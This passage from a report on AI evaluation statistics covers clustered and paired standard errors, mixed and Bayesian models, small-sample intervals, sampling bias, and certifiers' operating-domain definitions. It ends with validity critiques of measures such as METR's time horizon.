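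Qiu corrects for this by taking ρ from earlier results. Ten earlier submissions to SWE-bench were enough to predict, to within 3%, how much a typical new submission's standard deviation would change when its 40 tasks came from two or more repositories. For the plain success rate, widening the ordinary interval accordingly brought its coverage back to between 93% and 98% on the concentrated tests. But for the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, coverage on the ten-template test was still only 76%.

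However, a good fit of the formula does not prove that questions share a source. Qiu grouped the problems in MATH-500 by subject and level, and the design effect predicted the extra variance reasonably well. But that variance came from changes in the mix of subjects and levels between draws, and holding the mix constant removed it.

Languages can form a sample too. In *From tests to effect sizes*, Sälevä, Ataman and Lignos (2025) tested four language models on question answering in several languages. When they reran the models and resampled the questions, scores within one language had a standard deviation of about 1 point on average. The standard deviation between languages was 5 to 12 points, depending on the model. For an average over ten languages, a between-language standard deviation of 12 points contributes 3.8 points to the standard error, however many questions each language has.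 As with questions, this component matters only if the claim extends to languages outside the test.

### Comparing two models

Most readers of a score want to know whether one model is better than another. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 articles presenting benchmarks and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

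Where both models answered the same questions, the evaluator can do better than put two intervals side by side. Suppose model A answers 158 of the 198 questions correctly and model B answers 146, a difference of 6.1 points. Treating the two scores as independent gives:

SE = √(SE_A² + SE_B²) ≈ 4.2 points

The 95% interval for the difference then runs from −2.2 to 14.4 points, so B could be the better model. Suppose the answer sheets show that both models got 138 questions right and 32 wrong, that only A was right on 20, and that only B was right on 8. The 170 questions on which they agree contribute nothing to the difference. The evaluator can subtract B's mark from A's on each question and calculate the standard error of the mean difference, which is 2.6 points. The interval now runs from 0.9 to 11.2 points, which puts A ahead.

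This is the paired comparison that Miller recommends. It helps when the models tend to find the same questions hard, because a test that happens to be difficult then lowers both scores. In terms of the correlation r between the two models' marks:

SE² (paired) = SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B

In the example, r is about 0.6. The calculation requires the scores on each question, which published results often leave out, so Miller also asks developers to report the standard error of the difference and the correlation whenever they compare models.

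Before running a test, an evaluator can calculate the smallest difference between two models that it is likely to detect. Miller uses a false-alarm rate of 5% and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. On a test with 198 questions, the size of GPQA Diamond, the smallest detectable difference is about 13 points with one run per question and 7.5 points with ten. This assumes that success probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and that the two models' probabilities have a correlation of 0.5. Detecting a 3-point difference takes about 969 questions, even if there is no noise between runs. Developers often advertise gains smaller than 3 points, which would usually be impossible to tell from chance on a test the size of GPQA Diamond.

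### Mixed models

The methods above work directly with averages of marks. NIST's main proposal is to fit a *generalized linear mixed model* (GLMM), a regression that explains every mark by the ability of the model and the difficulty of the question. In its simplest form, with p_mi for the probability that model m answers question i correctly:

log(p_mi / (1 − p_mi)) = a_m − d_i, where d_i ~ Normal(0, σ²)

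The left side is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer, which can take any value, unlike a probability. The ability a_m is a *fixed effect*, a separate number for each model. The difficulty d_i is a *random effect*, because the regression treats the questions as draws from a population whose difficulties have a standard deviation of σ.

An ability of 4 and a σ of 4.4 reproduce the running example almost exactly. The model has log-odds of 4 on a question of average difficulty and is right 98% of the time, while on a question one standard deviation harder its log-odds are −0.4 and it is right 40% of the time. Generalized accuracy is the average of these probabilities over the whole distribution of difficulties, which is 80% here, with variance components close to 0.10 and 0.06. The evaluator has to average them because the 98% for a typical question would greatly overstate accuracy.

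Educational testers have used such equations for decades. *AI Measurement Science*, a 2026 textbook from Stanford by Truong and Koyejo, applies their methods to AI, treating evaluation as inference about a system's hidden properties. It covers item response theory, which estimates abilities and difficulties from individual answers. It also covers generalizability theory, which splits the variation in scores by source so that testers can decide how many questions and raters a test needs.

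NIST applied the approach to 22 leading language models and three benchmarks: GPQA Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. For GPQA Diamond, it compared intervals from three methods: a "simple average" with the ordinary standard error, a method that uses the repeated runs, and a generalized linear mixed model (GLMM). For benchmark accuracy, the repeated-run method is valid, and the simple average gave much wider intervals. For generalized accuracy, the simple average is valid but gave the widest intervals, while the GLMM gave the narrowest. The accuracy estimates were similar across the three methods.

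That gain depends on assumptions. The equation above uses one value of σ for all 22 models and treats a question that is hard for one as hard for all. Unless the evaluator adds terms for subject, it cannot describe two equally able models when one is strong in chemistry and the other in physics. NIST therefore limits its claim to well-specified GLMMs and notes that the fitted model gives evaluators some ways to check the specification. The averages need fewer assumptions, which is a good reason to report them as well.

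NIST also used the GLMM to estimate how hard each question is. On GPQA Diamond, chemistry questions were particularly difficult for the 22 models. The question writers' difficulty labels, which range from undergraduate to expert level, were only weakly related to NIST's estimates. People and language models may find different questions hard, or the labels may be poor even for people. In either case, balancing a test by these labels may not balance its difficulty for models.

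Splitting the variance into differences between questions and differences between runs can distinguish tests with the same average score. In BIG-Bench Hard, "Penguins in a Table" consists of word problems about small tables, and "Formal Fallacies" asks whether an argument is valid. A set of models averaged about 83% on both, but on the penguin questions their answers were more consistent from run to run and the differences between questions were larger. For a model that scores exactly 83% on both tasks, the total variance of a single mark is 0.83 × 0.17 ≈ 0.14 on each, so more variance between questions leaves less within them. An evaluator who wants a narrower interval for generalized accuracy should therefore add new questions to the penguin test, while rerunning existing questions helps more on Formal Fallacies.

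### Borrowing strength when data are scarce

Evaluations of *agents*, systems that use software tools to carry out tasks in many steps, often have few tasks because each attempt is expensive. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) reports that a single task in some benchmarks costs hundreds of dollars. The paper, from the UK AI Security Institute, presents a Bayesian version of the mixed model for data with several levels, such as runs within tasks, tasks within subject areas and subject areas within models.

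*Partial pooling* estimates a model's accuracy in one area by combining its score there with its average in other areas, weighting each by its precision. Suppose a model passes 9 of 10 tasks in one area, while its accuracy in other areas averages 60% with a standard deviation of 10 points. Ten tasks are some evidence about the area but leave a lot to chance, so the estimate falls between 60% and 90%. In a simplified calculation, chance contributes a variance of 0.6 × 0.4 / 10 = 0.024 to the area's score and real differences between areas contribute 0.01, so the area's own score gets a weight of 0.01 / 0.034, or 29%, and the estimate is 69%. If the model had passed 90 of 100 tasks, the weight would be 81% and the estimate 84%.

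Bayesian methods also require a *prior*, a probability distribution that describes what the evaluator considers plausible before seeing the results. They produce a distribution for each estimated quantity, and a 95% *credible interval* contains 95% of that distribution's probability. Luettgau and colleagues recommend using mildly informative priors and checking, before fitting the model, that the priors imply sensible scores. They respond to the objection that priors are subjective by noting that other researchers can criticize a written prior.

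The worked examples from Luettgau and colleagues help show when HiBayES is worth using. In one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. The credible interval for coding was 44% to 49%, practically the same as the ordinary 95% interval, so with this much data the simple formula is enough for each subject. The two methods differ more on the combined score. Averaging all 8,025 answers gives about 78%, because most of the questions test reasoning, whereas HiBayES puts overall performance midway between the coding score of 47% and the reasoning score of 84%. Luettgau and colleagues regard this lower figure as protection against overstatement. But choosing between the two figures means choosing a measurand, and a buyer whose work is mostly reasoning could fairly prefer the 78%.

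Another case used GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for AI assistants, with about ten attempts per task for each model and setting. On most tasks, a model passed either every attempt or none. A regression with a separate success probability for each task fitted these results better than one without. It also provided estimates of how reasoning effort, the amount of computation a model uses to think before it answers, affected success at each level of difficulty. More effort helped OpenAI's o3-mini at every level, but helped its o1 only on easy and medium tasks. When attempts on a task nearly always agree, the within-question variance is small, so by the formula for generalized accuracy a developer would learn more from new tasks than from ten attempts at the old ones.

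HiBayES helps most when results are nested, unequal in number and scarce, with fewer than about 20 data points per evaluation. The evaluator has to choose priors, compare candidate models and check that the fitting algorithm has converged. The software's documentation recommends using it only after exploring the data and understanding the candidate statistical model. When interpreting results, Luettgau and colleagues conclude that two models perform equally well if one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's. But a model with very few results has a wide interval, which could easily contain another model's narrow one even if the two do not perform equally well.

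### Small tests and near-perfect scores

The usual interval, the score ± 1.96 standard errors, relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent results approximately follow a bell curve. This interval is unreliable when there are few questions or a model gets nearly all of them right. If a model answers 29 of 30 questions correctly, the standard error is 3.3 percentage points and the interval runs from 90.2% to 103.1%. If it answers all 30 correctly, the standard error is zero, so the formula gives an accuracy of 100% with no uncertainty.

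The formula goes wrong because it calculates the standard error from the observed score, as if that were the true accuracy. E. B. Wilson proposed a better method in 1927. His interval contains every possible true accuracy that is within 1.96 standard errors of the observed score, using the standard error for that accuracy. For 29 right answers out of 30, the lower end is 83.3%, because the standard error at that accuracy is 6.8 points and the observed score is 1.96 standard errors above it. The full interval is 83% to 99%, and for 30 out of 30 it is 89% to 100%. A Bayesian interval that starts by treating all accuracies as equally likely is also 83% to 99% for 29 out of 30. For 158 out of 198, the ends of Wilson's interval differ from those of the usual interval by only about half a point.

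Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested these methods by simulation. They drew 100 true accuracies at random, simulated 200 sets of marks for each accuracy at test sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true accuracy. The usual 95% intervals contained it 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer. The ordinary bootstrap, which resamples individual questions, also fell short of 95%. Wilson's interval and the Bayesian interval came close to 95% at every size.

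Bowyer and colleagues found fewer alternatives to Bayesian methods in more complicated settings. When the simulated questions came in clusters, only a Bayesian model of the clusters gave correct intervals for small tests; the ordinary formula and the clustered standard error did not. Paired comparisons of two models gave a similar result. These tests somewhat favoured the Bayesian methods, because the true accuracies came from the uniform distribution that the methods used as their prior. But when the true accuracies were mostly high or mostly low, Bayesian coverage generally stayed at least as good as that of the usual intervals.

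Bowyer and colleagues accept that the usual formula works for benchmarks with thousands of questions, but they don't name a safe minimum size because it depends on the case. They argue that the alternatives are about as easy to use and no worse on large tests. Simulations in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) support the warning against bootstrap intervals below 100 questions, but they qualify the claim about large tests by showing that Bowyer and colleagues' paired method deteriorates beyond about 125 questions. Arawjo adds that mixed models are hard to fit to small data sets. The accompanying software chooses a method by sample size and type of data, and reports no statistics for fewer than 15 questions.

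### Questions that nobody drew at random

Every interval for generalized accuracy assumes a random sample, and benchmark compilers almost never draw one. GPQA Diamond's compilers, for example, chose its questions with a filter. According to *EvalSafetyGap*, Bean and colleagues found in their review that 27% of benchmarks relied at least partly on convenience sampling, or taking the cases that are easiest to get. A critic can reasonably ask what the ±5.6 points refer to if the questions were not randomly sampled.

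The objection is strongest when selection depends on difficulty. Suppose a model would answer 80% of all graduate-level science questions correctly, and the compilers are 20% more likely to keep a question that it gets wrong. Its expected score on their test is 76.9%. With 198 questions, the interval is about ±5.9 points and usually still includes 80%. With 19,800 questions, it narrows to ±0.6 points and almost never includes 80%, because a larger test does not correct the selection bias.

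*Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) demonstrates this effect by sampling AI responses that people had accepted or rejected. When rejected responses were about twice as likely as others to enter the sample, the bias persisted as the sample grew, and the 95% intervals contained the true value far less than 95% of the time. The statistician Xiao-Li Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox, in which more data makes people more confident in a wrong answer. A correction that combines a few human labels with many machine predictions did not help, because the labelled cases had the same bias.

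Statisticians have several replies to this objection. One is to limit the claim to accuracy on the benchmark itself. An interval for that accuracy requires the runs to be independent but doesn't require the questions to be a sample, so the objection doesn't apply. However, the interval then covers only the benchmark's 198 questions, and buyers rarely want to know about those alone.

Another reply is that Miller's unseen population is a deliberate fiction, used to infer the underlying skill from the particular questions. The interval then shows how much the score would vary if the same compilers produced more tests in the same way, which is a useful minimum for the uncertainty. If two models differ by less than this, the test doesn't justify ranking them, whether or not its questions resemble real work. But a hospital or law firm has no particular reason to care about the questions those compilers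 would accept. For such users, the interval leaves out the difference between those questions and their own tasks, which may be the largest source of uncertainty.

The best reply is to draw the sample properly. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation* argues for *probability sampling*, in which every case in a defined population has a known chance of selection. The evaluator can then correct for cases that were more likely to be selected, and the formulas apply to a real population. This requires a list of cases, or a procedure that could reach any of them. A company that logs its users' requests has such a list for past requests but not for future ones. Certifiers ask developers to define the domain before anyone samples from it.

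## The certifiers' view that the operating domain must be defined first

A certifier has to know which cases a performance figure covers before it can accept the figure as evidence. TÜV AUSTRIA and the machine-learning institute at Johannes Kepler University Linz have worked on this problem since 2019. In their view, a figure means nothing until someone has defined the system's operating domain and drawn the test cases from it at random.

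Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023), in *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*, illustrate the argument with an imaginary knife. Its makers develop it on apples, broccoli, ripe watermelons and a few other foods, and sell it for cutting vegetables. Buyers then find that it fails on one variety of apple and some unripe melons, and that it nearly always fails outside the kitchen. "Cutting vegetables" is an intended purpose, but it doesn't specify which vegetables, how often each comes up or in whose kitchen. Nessler and colleagues would ask how likely the knife is to fail when someone prepares a meal in a private household in Europe. A test can estimate that probability, which would probably differ in a restaurant or a household in China.

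Engineers cannot prove that a large neural network is correct, as they sometimes can for a conventional program. The network may handle several inputs correctly and fail on another that lies among them. Nessler and colleagues therefore want evaluators to measure performance on random samples, much as medical researchers measure the effect of a drug. They call the quality that such a test can establish *functional trustworthiness*, which requires a precise definition of the domain, minimum performance requirements based on a risk analysis, and a statistical test of those requirements on independent random samples.

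This rules out certification on a fixed test set. Fixed benchmarks are useful in research for comparing training methods under the same conditions. But if one set of questions decided who could sell a product, nobody could be sure that the developers had not learned something about the questions. Nessler and colleagues want evaluators to draw the test cases after training has finished.

The certifiers also object to the wording of the draft EU AI Act, which called for "sufficiently representative" data. They consider the phrase meaningless for a test set unless the cases are a random sample from a well-defined distribution. TÜV AUSTRIA's *Position Paper EU AI Act* (2023) adds the practical objection that different testing bodies could reach different verdicts under the definition used at the time.

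### A domain definition in three parts

In *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems*, Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues (2025) call their version a Stochastic Application Domain Definition. It describes the intended use and operating context, including how the system's inputs arise in practice. It also sets technical requirements for those inputs, such as camera settings and the metadata to record with each image. Its last part is a sampling procedure that anyone with access to the whole domain could follow to draw independent cases. This procedure determines the *reference distribution*, which is how often each kind of case occurs in the population from which the test cases are drawn.

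Nessler and colleagues ask for a description of how someone could, at least in theory, gather random cases one at a time until the sample covered the whole domain. The procedure has to be described in words because no one can write down the probability of every possible photograph.

Schweighofer and colleagues give the example of a system that looks for scratches in the paint of metal parts. The parts come from a machine that several sites in Austria use, and company B wants to know whether the system would work on its own machine. B can check the operating context to see whether its machine is of the right kind, and the technical requirements to see which sizes and colours of part the system accepts and what resolution the photographs need. If everything matches, B knows that the system is applicable, but not whether it is accurate enough.

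Suppose 80% of the parts are blue and 20% are red, and the supplier reports an accuracy of 80%. If the evaluator drew parts at random from production, B can expect the system to judge about 80% of production parts correctly, but it could be right on every blue part and wrong on every red one. If the evaluator instead drew equal numbers of each colour, the same 80% means the system is right on at least 60% of red parts, even if it is right on every blue one.

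Without knowing the sampling procedure, B cannot tell these cases apart. A system that is right on all blue parts and no red ones would score 80% on the random sample and 50% on the balanced one. A score of 80% on the balanced sample could mean an accuracy anywhere from 68% to 92% in production, depending on which colour the system handles better.

### What each sampling design supports

The usual designs differ in what an evaluator may claim from the results. Suppose the system is right on 95% of blue parts, 60% of red ones, and 88% of all parts in production, and the evaluator can test only 200 parts.

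In *simple random sampling*, every part has the same chance of selection. The score estimates production accuracy directly, and the ordinary formula gives its standard error. But the sample will contain only about 40 red parts, so it supports a much weaker claim about accuracy on them.

In *stratified sampling*, the evaluator divides the population into groups, called strata, and draws a random sample from each. With 100 parts of each colour, the results support a separate claim for each colour. To estimate production accuracy, the evaluator weights each colour's accuracy a by its share W of production:

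accuracy = Σ W_h × a_h, with SE² = Σ W_h² × a_h(1 − a_h) / n_h

where n_h is the number of parts tested in stratum h. Here the weighted accuracy is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 60% = 88%. The unweighted average, 77.5%, would be the accuracy at a factory that paints half its parts red. If company B is such a factory, it can calculate this from the published results for each colour.

In *cluster sampling*, the evaluator draws whole groups at random and tests everything in them, usually because this is cheaper. Suppose the paint shop hangs 20 parts of one colour on each rack, and the evaluator picks ten racks. The results still support a claim about all production, but a less precise one, because results from the same rack tend to be similar, as do results on test questions about the same passage. Even if the parts on a rack share only their colour, the design effect is about 4.5, so the 200 parts give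 about as much precision as 44 independent ones.

| Design, 200 parts | Standard error, all production (points) | Standard error, red parts (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Simple random | 2.3 | 7.7, with 40 red parts |
| Stratified, 100 of each colour | 2.0 | 4.9 |
| Ten racks of 20 parts | 4.9 | 7.7, with two red racks |

All ten racks would be blue about one time in nine. The score would then be around 95%, and an evaluator using the ordinary formula would report an interval of about ±3 points, which excludes the true 88%.

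Evaluators can also sample in stages, for example by drawing factories first, then racks, then parts. This is useful when a list of factories exists but a list of parts does not. A claim about all factories then depends mainly on how many factories they sampled. If they chose two factories because they were nearby, the results support a claim about only those two.

The choice of unit matters as well. Schweighofer and colleagues describe an early pneumonia detector whose developers used 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. They split the images at random into 80% for training and 20% for validation, so many patients had images in both sets, and the model learned to use features of individual patients. When the developers later kept each patient's images in the same set, performance fell. The original score measured performance on more X-rays of patients already in the training data,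 but a hospital needs to know how the model performs on new patients.

Nessler and colleagues accept departures from simple random sampling as long as there is a precise mathematical justification for each system. An evaluator may use stratified sampling with unequal rates, drawing critical cases more often than they occur and adjusting the calculation accordingly.

### Operational design domains for vehicles

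Engineers of automated vehicles define the domain as part of the design. SAE J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation, uses the term *operational design domain* (ODD), and ISO 34503, an international standard from 2023, sorts the attributes of an ODD into scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements, which include other road users and the vehicle itself. An imaginary driverless shuttle might have these entries:

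| Attribute | Boundary | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Road (scenery) | Streets on the operator's map, no tunnels | Compare the vehicle's position with the map |
| Rain (environment) | Up to 5 mm per hour | Rain gauge |
| Light (environment) | At least 10 lux | Light meter |
| Other traffic (dynamic) | Cars, cyclists and pedestrians, no trams | Route plan, and labels on the test recordings |
| Own speed (dynamic) | Up to 30 km/h | Speedometer |

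A boundary is useful only if somebody can check it, which is why "up to 5 mm per hour" is a better limit than "light rain". For attributes without a scale, such as types of road user, the author must list the permitted categories and say whether anything missing from the list is allowed. If horse-drawn carriages aren't listed, they are outside the shuttle's domain if the list is complete, but inside it if the author meant only to exclude trams.

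The measuring instrument has an uncertainty too. If the rain gauge has a standard uncertainty of 0.5 mm per hour, a reading of 4.9 mm per hour could easily come from rain above the limit of 5. Metrologists add a guard band to allow for this. The operator might stop the shuttle at a reading of 4 mm per hour, two standard uncertainties below the limit.

During testing, the evaluator also has to check that the test cases cover each attribute, which means counting the recordings in each part of the permitted range, for instance between 4 and 5 mm of rain per hour. A boundary is credible only if the system still performs well just inside it, and a random sample may contain few cases there. TÜV AUSTRIA's auditors have found domains that failed this kind of check. Schweighofer and colleagues describe one type of case in which the developer trained and tested a system on data from Germany, Austria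 and Switzerland but intended it for use throughout Europe. In another, the developer simulated some operating conditions with image filters and never collected real images of them.

An ODD of this kind corresponds to the operating context and input requirements in TÜV AUSTRIA's definition. It specifies the permitted conditions but not how often each occurs, so it does not fix a reference distribution. *Approach for Argumenting Safety on Basis of an Operational Design Domain* (2024) calls the ODD a "representative model of the real world" in which the vehicle should operate. To be statistically representative, the model would also need to specify how often each condition occurs.

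The idea has spread beyond vehicles. *Trustworthiness Assurance Assessment for High Risk AI Based Systems* applies ODDs to systems that the EU AI Act classifies as high-risk, and uses them to quantify the risks that remain.

### Two domains in aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) separates the domain of the whole system from that of its machine-learning component. The *operational domain* covers the conditions in which the whole system should work, including geography and weather. The operational design domain (ODD) refines these conditions for the component, in enough detail to guide the collection of training and test data. For a hypothetical system that finds the runway in camera images, the operational domain might include landings in haze. The ODD would then need limits on contrast, blur and the size of the runway in the image.

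EASA also expects applicants to account for dependencies between parameters, where the permitted range of one depends on the value of another. For example, the shuttle's operator could allow 30 km/h on dry roads but only 15 km/h in the rain. A table with a separate range for each parameter would either permit 30 km/h in the rain or forbid it on dry roads.

Road engineers usually develop an ODD from driving scenarios. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Pai, Escorihuela and colleagues, 2023) starts from the data instead, and proposes dimensions for describing each parameter and categories for the data a system may receive. This is closer to what someone sampling a test set needs, since the test set consists of data.

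The method for defining the operating domain is still unsettled. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, 2026) points out that EASA leaves the choice of tools and processes open. It proposes steps that lead from a description of the system's operation to the component's operational design domain (ODD). *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications Compatible to Future EASA* (Werner, 2025) includes a taxonomy and a formal language for describing operational domains.

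EASA's rules are not final either. In November 2025 the agency proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. EASA (2026) then released a third version of its technical guidance, open for comment until August 2026. In a paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) suggests asking every applicant what the boundaries of the intended domain are and what the system should not be used for.

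### Contraindications in LNE's standard

LNE asks developers a similar question. Its certification standard for AI, which a working group of developers, evaluators and users began drafting in 2020, covers all kinds of machine-learning systems. According to Delaborde's *AI Processes Certification*, developers must document the intended operating domain, the contraindications and the non-indications, and identify the factors that influence performance. Delaborde presented the operating domain and the influencing factors as open questions in 2025, so each developer must determine them without an agreed method.

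The terms come from medicine. A contraindication is a reason to expect harm from a treatment, while a non-indication is a use for which nobody has established a benefit. A form from HAS (2022), the French health authority, applies both to medical devices that use machine learning. Manufacturers must list patient characteristics that make the device unsuitable, such as pregnancy, asthma or lower-limb amputation, and specify environmental conditions such as brightness. For the scratch detector, a very glossy paint whose reflections look like scratches would be a contraindication, and wooden parts would be a non-indication because nobody has tested the detector on them.

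Separating the two gives a buyer more information than a single boundary does. The maker of the scratch detector knows that it fails on glossy paint, but it might work well on wood. A buyer with wooden parts could reasonably pay for a test, whereas one with glossy parts should look for another product.

LNE and TÜV AUSTRIA differ in what their certificates cover. LNE's *Certification of processes for AI* describes a voluntary certificate that covers how a company designs, develops, evaluates and maintains its systems, but not the product itself. Follow-up audits take place after 12 and 24 months, and the certificate is renewed after three years. The standard sets objectives without imposing technical solutions, so developers decide how to make a test set representative and independent. Certifying processes allows one audit to cover many products. Delaborde names testing cost and differences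 between sectors among the obstacles to certifying each product separately.

TÜV AUSTRIA objects to certifying risky AI by reviewing documents alone. The objection applies only partly to LNE's procedure, which includes an on-site audit and requires developers to test their systems in real operating conditions. But LNE's certificate confirms that a developer had a sound way of producing a performance figure, so a buyer who wants assurance about the figure itself needs a test of the product. TÜV AUSTRIA's scheme includes such a test, but Schweighofer and colleagues say that it is neither accredited nor the formal assessment that the AI Act requires.

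### Objections to defining the domain first

People can read the same domain definition differently. Suppose the sampling procedure for the scratch detector covers "parts from normal production". One engineer includes parts from the first minutes after the machine starts, and another leaves them out. If these parts make up 10% of output and the system is right on half of them, compared with 88% of the rest, the first engineer is measuring an accuracy of 84.2% and the second an accuracy of 88%.

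Schweighofer and colleagues accept that the text cannot be fully formal. They reply that the true domain is what an "average informed user" would understand the text to mean, which they treat as the combined reading of many reasonably informed people. Courts do something similar in product liability cases when they ask how an average consumer would understand a label or advertisement.

This reply gives auditors a standard for settling a dispute, but not a measure of how much informed readers agree. They could get one by giving the text to several engineers who had no part in the development and asking each to draw a sample or sort borderline parts. The spread of their results would estimate what metrologists call definitional uncertainty and could go into the uncertainty budget. A large spread would be a reason to rewrite the text before testing anything.

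Random sampling also finds few examples of rare combinations. Suppose 20% of the shuttle's journeys are at night, 5% are in rain and 10% involve a cyclist crossing in front of it. If these conditions are independent, all three occur in one journey in a thousand. A random sample of 1,000 journeys has a 37% chance of containing none of these journeys. A shuttle that failed on all of them would lose only 0.1 percentage points of overall accuracy, although they may be the journeys on which someone gets hurt.

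The certifiers can answer that evaluators should draw such cases deliberately and set a separate minimum performance requirement for them. This works well for combinations that someone has thought of, but it cannot cover every possible combination. Even five attributes with four levels each have 1,024 combinations, and testing each one 100 times would take more than 100,000 cases. Nessler and colleagues concede that a large effort is inevitable for many applications. They would allow synthetic cases to make up part of the sample if the evaluator can justify this mathematically.

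The most practical objection is that a developer can make a claim safer by narrowing the domain. The maker of the scratch detector could exclude red parts and advertise 95% accuracy instead of 88% without improving the system. The claim would be true, but a factory that paints half its parts red would still have to inspect half its output by hand. The figure is also likely to be too high if the developer chooses the boundary after seeing the results, because some of the excluded cases will have failed by chance. Defining the domain before testing prevents this bias, but the developer can still choose a narrow domain.

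A narrow domain is sometimes the right choice. For example, a shuttle that stays off the road in heavy rain may still be worth having. Buyers can judge whether a domain is too narrow if the supplier reports how much of the intended use it covers, as in "95% accuracy on the 80% of parts that are blue". They also need a way to recognise cases outside the domain when the system is in use. Checking a part's colour is easy, but other boundaries, such as an unfamiliar kind of scratch, are much harder to monitor.

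## The validity critics' view that error bars can surround the wrong quantity

Validity critics argue that the largest uncertainty about a performance figure often comes from inferring the claim from the test result, and that the usual interval leaves this uncertainty out. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) gives the example of AIME, a mathematics exam taken without a calculator. Its questions use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score would not predict how it does with larger ones. An evaluator could draw AIME questions at random, run each one many times and report an interval of ±1 point, but an engineering firm that needs long calculations would still know little about whether the model suits it.

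*Construct validity* is the degree to which a score supports a claim about a concept, or construct. The idea comes from psychological testing, which measures traits such as personality that nobody can observe directly. *External validity* is the degree to which a result holds outside the test setting. A claim about "arithmetic" based on AIME scores lacks construct validity, because the exam leaves out much of arithmetic. A claim about small sums lacks external validity if the model gets them right in an exam question but wrong in the middle of a long email thread.

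### The steps from a score to a claim

Suppose a developer tests a model on programming tasks and then claims that it can do a software engineer's work. The claim depends on five inferences:

| Inference | How it can fail | Does the usual interval cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| The marks show the model's success rate on these tasks | Chance in the runs, scoring mistakes | Chance only |
| The rate holds for other tasks of the same kind | Chance in the choice of tasks, biased selection | Chance only |
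| Such tasks require the ability that the claim names | The model passes by another route, or the test omits part of the ability | No |
| The ability carries over to ordinary work | Vague instructions, unfamiliar code, colleagues who want different things | No |
| The work benefits | Engineers ignore the output, or spend longer checking it than it saves | No |

Construct validity concerns whether the tasks require the ability, and external validity concerns whether the ability carries over to ordinary work. The claim needs all five inferences to hold, so a precise success rate cannot make up for a weak connection between the tasks and the job.

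### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes one of the best-known figures of this kind. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the *50% time horizon* because the real-world meaning of benchmark results was unclear. The horizon is the time a human expert needs for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. A two-hour horizon therefore describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the model runs.

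The calculation starts with about 230 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, METR pays skilled people to attempt them and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For the rest, researchers estimate the time. The model then attempts each task several times, and each attempt counts as a pass or a fail. METR (2026) gives the curve that it fits to the results:

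p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% horizon, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of 12 hours and a β of 0.6, a model would complete 82% of one-hour tasks and 30% of 48-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon would be about 70 minutes.

METR obtains the interval with a *hierarchical bootstrap*. The software draws task families at random with replacement, so some appear twice and others not at all. It does the same with the tasks in each family and the attempts at each task, then fits the curve again. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the horizons forms the interval. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR,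 does not take the 12-hour estimate literally, partly because the suite has few very long tasks. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

METR's latest estimate, published on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), is much higher. Citing coverage in The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons double every 3.6 months.

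The same update included tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff judged none of the new AI evaluations designed by models to be useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A week-long horizon on tasks with checkable answers is therefore poor evidence that a model can do a researcher's week of work, which includes deciding what to test.

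### What resampling cannot reveal

Every resampled suite contains only tasks from the original. If none of those tasks depends on knowing a client's habits, the interval cannot reflect how the model does on tasks that do.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how its task suite differs from ordinary work. The tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria that a program can check, whereas most jobs involve other people and results that no algorithm can score. The human completion times come from people new to the task, who are more like new hires than experienced team members. METR also found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when their results were scored as a whole rather than by automatic checks.

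Opus 4.6 could get the same results on METR's suite in two hypothetical situations. In the first, real tasks are as hard for it as test tasks of the same length, so its horizon at work is 12 hours. In the second, each real task is as hard as a test task ten times as long, so its horizon at work is 1.2 hours. The bootstrap uses only the test results, so it gives an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours in both. Adding more tasks like the existing ones would narrow the interval around 12 hours, even if the horizon at work were 1.2 hours. The factor of ten is invented, but Naam (2026) estimates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that extrapolations from METR's chart are more than thirty times the horizons seen inside OpenAI and Google.

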